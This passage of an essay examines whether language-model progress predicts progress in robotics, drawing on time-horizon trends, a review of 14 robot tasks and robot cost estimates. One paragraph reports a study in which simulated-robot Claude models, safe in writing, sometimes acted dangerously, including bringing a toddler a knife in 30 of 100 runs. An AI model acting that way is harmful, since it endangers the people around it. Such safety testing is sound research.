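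Forecasts also often mix up a model's ability, a robot's reliability and deployment. A model has the ability to do a task if it can complete it with a robot at all, perhaps once in several attempts. Reliability is how often the whole machine succeeds, including in places nobody prepared for it. Deployment means people use the robot for real work, which also depends on its price, regulation and whether they want it. Gains by software agents are mainly evidence about ability.

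### A robot as one more tool

In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola makes the case for fast progress in robotics. Language models already use calculators, web search and whole computers as tools, and he argues that a robot can be another. Researchers had long thought the models useful for high-level planning but unsuited to full control of a robot, because they respond slowly and have a poor understanding of space and physical cause and effect. Isola thinks these limits are "starting to melt away" with models such as Fable and Astra.

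Isola's argument is mostly about how fast ability could spread. Most robots today run an onboard model that engineers have adapted to that type of robot, so each new type takes considerable work. A general model runs in the cloud and isn't tuned to any particular body. A manufacturer only has to give it access to the robot's sensors and motors, which may take no more than a software update. The robot needs no new processor, and each improvement to the model reaches every connected robot at once. Isola accepts that dedicated systems still perform far better than robots controlled by a language model, but he expects many robots to become somewhat capable quickly.

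The embodied exam supports the part about bodies, since its coding agents operated 47 types of simulated robot without any changes for robotics. It provides less evidence about physical robots, whose connections can be badly documented, as the teams in Project Fetch found.

Isola has two reservations about controlling robots with language models. Commands arrive late because the model responds slowly and the internet adds a delay. Control by a language model may also be less reliable than established robot software, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous. He suspects that both problems can be overcome. A model can already partly solve the delay by writing a program that runs on the robot itself and reacts quickly. Reliability is harder to judge from demonstrations, which seldom include the failures. Isola also notes that hackers could exploit the connection between robot and model.

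*The AI industrial explosion*, part of a series on LessWrong, argues more generally that an AI that can do essentially all remote work can probably operate robots too. This is hard to dispute, since people already operate robots remotely, for instance to record training demonstrations. But the argument applies only to an AI that can do essentially all remote work, and a model can be excellent at terminal tasks while still being far from that.

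### What language models may lack

The best-known sceptics doubt that training on language produces the right kind of understanding. Isola cites the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's objection that language models have poor spatial intelligence, the ability to work out where things are and how they relate to each other. If this were the main obstacle, telling a model where things are should help it a great deal. A cursor that measured distance did help Claude Mythos Preview a great deal with a robot arm. But in the embodied exam, giving GPT-6 Astra exact object positions closed only about a third of the gap between its scores with and without full access to the simulator. Poor spatial intelligence is therefore a real weakness, but it does not explain most of the strongest model's remaining failures.

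Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, goes further. He left Meta to build "world models" at his startup AMI and considers large language models a dead end, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. A world model learns how physical surroundings behave, so that it can predict what an action would do. 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026) counts both Li and LeCun among those now entering this field, so each has a stake in the alternative to language models. (The companies that sell language models have the opposite stake.)

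LeCun explained his reasoning in Seoul in October, in remarks that IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) relays from The Korea Herald. A language model learns to predict the next word, which works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. As evidence, he pointed out that no robot can do a task without any training and no car can drive itself everywhere, while a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

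Parts of this can be tested, and the claim about robots already looks too strong. Astra solved a third of the hard tasks in the embodied exam from camera images and joint readings, and it steered a car around a whole course of cones on its second attempt. OpenAI may have included robot data in Astra's training, but as far as is publicly known, nobody had trained it on those tasks. The claim about cars still stands, because a slow lap between cones is very different from driving in traffic.

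Other parts of LeCun's view are harder to test. The introduction to a September lecture by LeCun, in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, states that AI will *never* get past the threshold of the physical world with language and tokens alone. (Tokens are the small pieces into which a model divides its data.) No result in a given year could refute "never". A success by Astra wouldn't refute a claim about language alone either, because, as Isola notes, the systems that people still call language models now handle other kinds of data too. The useful version of LeCun's view is a prediction that robot scores will level off while coding scores keep rising, but robot scores didn't level off in 2026.

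In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He thought the reason was that evolution had refined movement over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought over far less time. People find walking easy because they aren't aware of the difficult part of it.

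The simulated humanoid test by Artificial Analysis comes close to checking this with a single body, because in some of its ten tasks the model must first work something out, such as the sum to show on an abacus. GPT-6.2 Astra got the abacus and a toy piano right in every episode, and most models usually played the full melody. The models' failures with laundry and dishes fit Moravec's pattern, but it doesn't explain their faultless walking or Astra's success at fitting a part onto a cart. The contrast may be as much between easy and hard objects as between thinking and moving, since an abacus bead moves along a rod while a shirt can fold in any direction.

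Moravec's observation also concerns which skills are hard for machines, and machines can start out poor at a skill and still improve quickly. We need measurements over several years to make a forecast.

### Doubling times for software and for cars

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made the most direct attempt to test whether progress in software predicts progress in robotics in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR had introduced this measure for software, and the paper estimates it for other domains using nine existing benchmarks and data on self-driving cars.

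For the benchmarks, METR assumed that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. In slightly simplified notation,

P(success) = c + (1 − c) · σ(β · log₂(h / t)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, c is the chance of guessing correctly, and β measures how strongly length affects success. With no guessing and β = 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Where METR had results for separate tasks or difficulty levels, it estimated both h and β. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed β = 0.6, the average for its software tasks, and looked for the h that would produce that score.

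| Domain | Horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | – | About 20 months |

Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows 8-fold, while one that doubles every seven months, METR's longer-run figure for software, grows about 380-fold. If cars are typical of physical machines, a forecast that applies the software trend to robots will be far too high within a few years.

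The car data are weak. They come from a website that combines driver surveys with data from two tracking apps. They record how far a car travels before the driver takes over, and METR converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If takeovers happen at random, on average once every k minutes, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), so the 50% horizon is k · ln 2, or about 0.69k. Drivers may use the system mainly where they know it works, which would make it look better than it is. METR is more concerned that Waymo, which doesn't publish comparable data, is probably far ahead of Tesla. The 20 months may therefore describe Tesla better than it describes self-driving in general.

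Another problem with the comparison is that Tesla's system is built for driving, so its progress is not direct evidence of how fast general models improve at controlling machines. METR's other physical data came from RLBench, a simulated robot-arm benchmark. METR took human times for 18 tasks from the length of the demonstrations and had no success rates for individual tasks. The comparison shows that a physical skill can improve much more slowly than coding, but not that Astra's robot skills will.

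Later progress on desktop tasks is a more encouraging precedent. METR estimated that these tasks were about two years behind software and mathematics, and didn't know whether such lagging domains would catch up or stagnate. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* noted at the time that the best agents scored around 40% on OSWorld, well below the human score of about 73%. By June 2026 the best models scored about 85% on the repaired version of the test. The early failures resembled those of today's robots. Of 550 failures that OSWorld's creators examined, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the agent had planned the right steps. Robots using ROSWORLD's keyboard likewise tended to choose the right key but miss it.

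The comparison is limited because developers can have models practise clicking on screenshots an enormous number of times at low cost. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the scores of its own attempts. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* contrasts the costs of language benchmarks with those of physical robots, where somebody has to buy the machine and put everything back after each attempt. A simulator removes the need to put things back, but large-scale simulation isn't cheap either, and what a robot learns in simulation still has to work in the physical world.

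If recent gains come mostly from practice on tasks that are easy to score, robots should lag most on tasks that simulators model poorly, such as handling cloth. If they come mostly from a general improvement in reasoning and vision, robots should benefit more evenly. A forecast probably depends mainly on which explanation is right, and developers don't publish enough about their training to settle it. On its later page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still describes similar exponential trends across domains, at very different levels, and expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

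### Fourteen jobs for a robot

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for Epoch AI, reviewed what the best robots of any kind could do by themselves. It rated how close each of 14 tasks was to practical use in February 2026.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In production | Picking varied items in a warehouse; inspecting things underwater |
| Pilot use | Delivering food; carrying a person through a building |
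| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least pilot use, but only one of the other 11 tasks had. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation tolerates larger errors. A robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. Warehouse picking works because the company can design the surroundings to suit the robot.

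Their most important finding is that developers rarely show a robot coping with new objects and places. They regard this kind of generalization as the main bottleneck, and Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said much the same of the industry in August, according to 文汇报. In one demonstration, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence unlocked a door by turning a key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock. Demonstrations of laundry and tidying were the exceptions. Another Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it hadn't seen, and the company reports success rates of 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans.

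Speed mattered less, even though the robots typically took 3 to 10 times as long as a person. A robot that works 20 hours a day makes up for some of that, and few people would mind if it took all afternoon to do the laundry while they were out.

In February, Rivière and Denain expected general models to help with the thinking, such as deciding where objects belong, while most of the robots in their review used networks further trained on each task. By December, however, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cited two studies in which Astra beat leading VLAs at handling objects. The humanoid test by Artificial Analysis scored each task in ten scenes that differed from the practice scenes, so it also measured whether ability carries over to new settings, which Rivière and Denain had found missing. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead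 of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. These results are good evidence that the models' ability carries over to new rooms, at least in simulation.

Businesses pay for robots that are much more reliable than this. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4% and no human help. In commercial use, the company's robots folded more than 200,000 towels in three months. Napkins and towels vary much less than the items in a family's laundry basket.

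A 50% horizon doesn't show how far a system is from being reliable enough to deploy. Under METR's assumption for cars, raising the share of trips completed without a takeover from 50% to 99% requires failures to become 69 times rarer, or about six doublings of the horizon. That would take ten years at the pace METR measured for Tesla, and two years if the doubling time were four months. Uncertainty about the trend therefore matters far more for predicting deployment than for predicting the next impressive demonstration.

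Safe behaviour in text may be an even poorer guide to behaviour in robotics than skill in software is. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the 30% isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. The experiment didn't compare generations of models, so it doesn't show whether the gap between text and robotics is shrinking.

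### Able to do the work, at five times the cost

A reliable robot may still be too expensive to use. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) rates how well today's robots can perform tasks in American jobs. It covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, as 최 (2026) reports in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. Physical tasks take up 46% of working time, and robots can do the tasks that fill 74% of that time, or 34% of all working time.

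This sounds much more optimistic than Rivière and Denain's review, but the two measure different things. The index includes work that robots can do in tidy warehouses or on unpredictable roads, and also work they can do only in surroundings designed for them, such as an assembly line. Driving and warehouse jobs score high, while nursing and general repair score low because robots can do little of that work even under tightly controlled conditions.

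Robots can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. For example, a robot with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the result. Automating all of this would cost about five times as much as paying a person. If robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, Anthropic estimates that it will take 40 years for robots to compete on cost for 10% of job tasks.

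The estimate depends heavily on that 3%. If prices fell by 3% a year, they would reach about 30% of today's level in 40 years. If they fell by 10% a year, they would get there in about 12. Isola's argument is relevant because a general model could remove much of the engineering that each new robot job now requires. Where that engineering is a large part of the cost, the total could fall faster than in the past. But better language models don't directly make motors or maintenance cheaper, and the models cost money to run.

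Anthropic also found that over the past 50 years, robots became able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't yet do each year. At that pace, the share they can't do would shrink only from 26% to about 21% in the next decade. General models could break this trend, but a forecaster should probably start from it and then say how large a break to expect and why.

People have predicted the deployment of robots far too early, but have also underestimated their abilities. Bhamidipaty and colleagues recount that a Wall Street analyst told TIME in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and that a South Korean minister predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of the Robot Olympics, a set of challenges meant to be beyond current robots, says he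 "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots learned both from demonstrations, using only vision. They beat his challenges within months, with an average success rate of about 52%.
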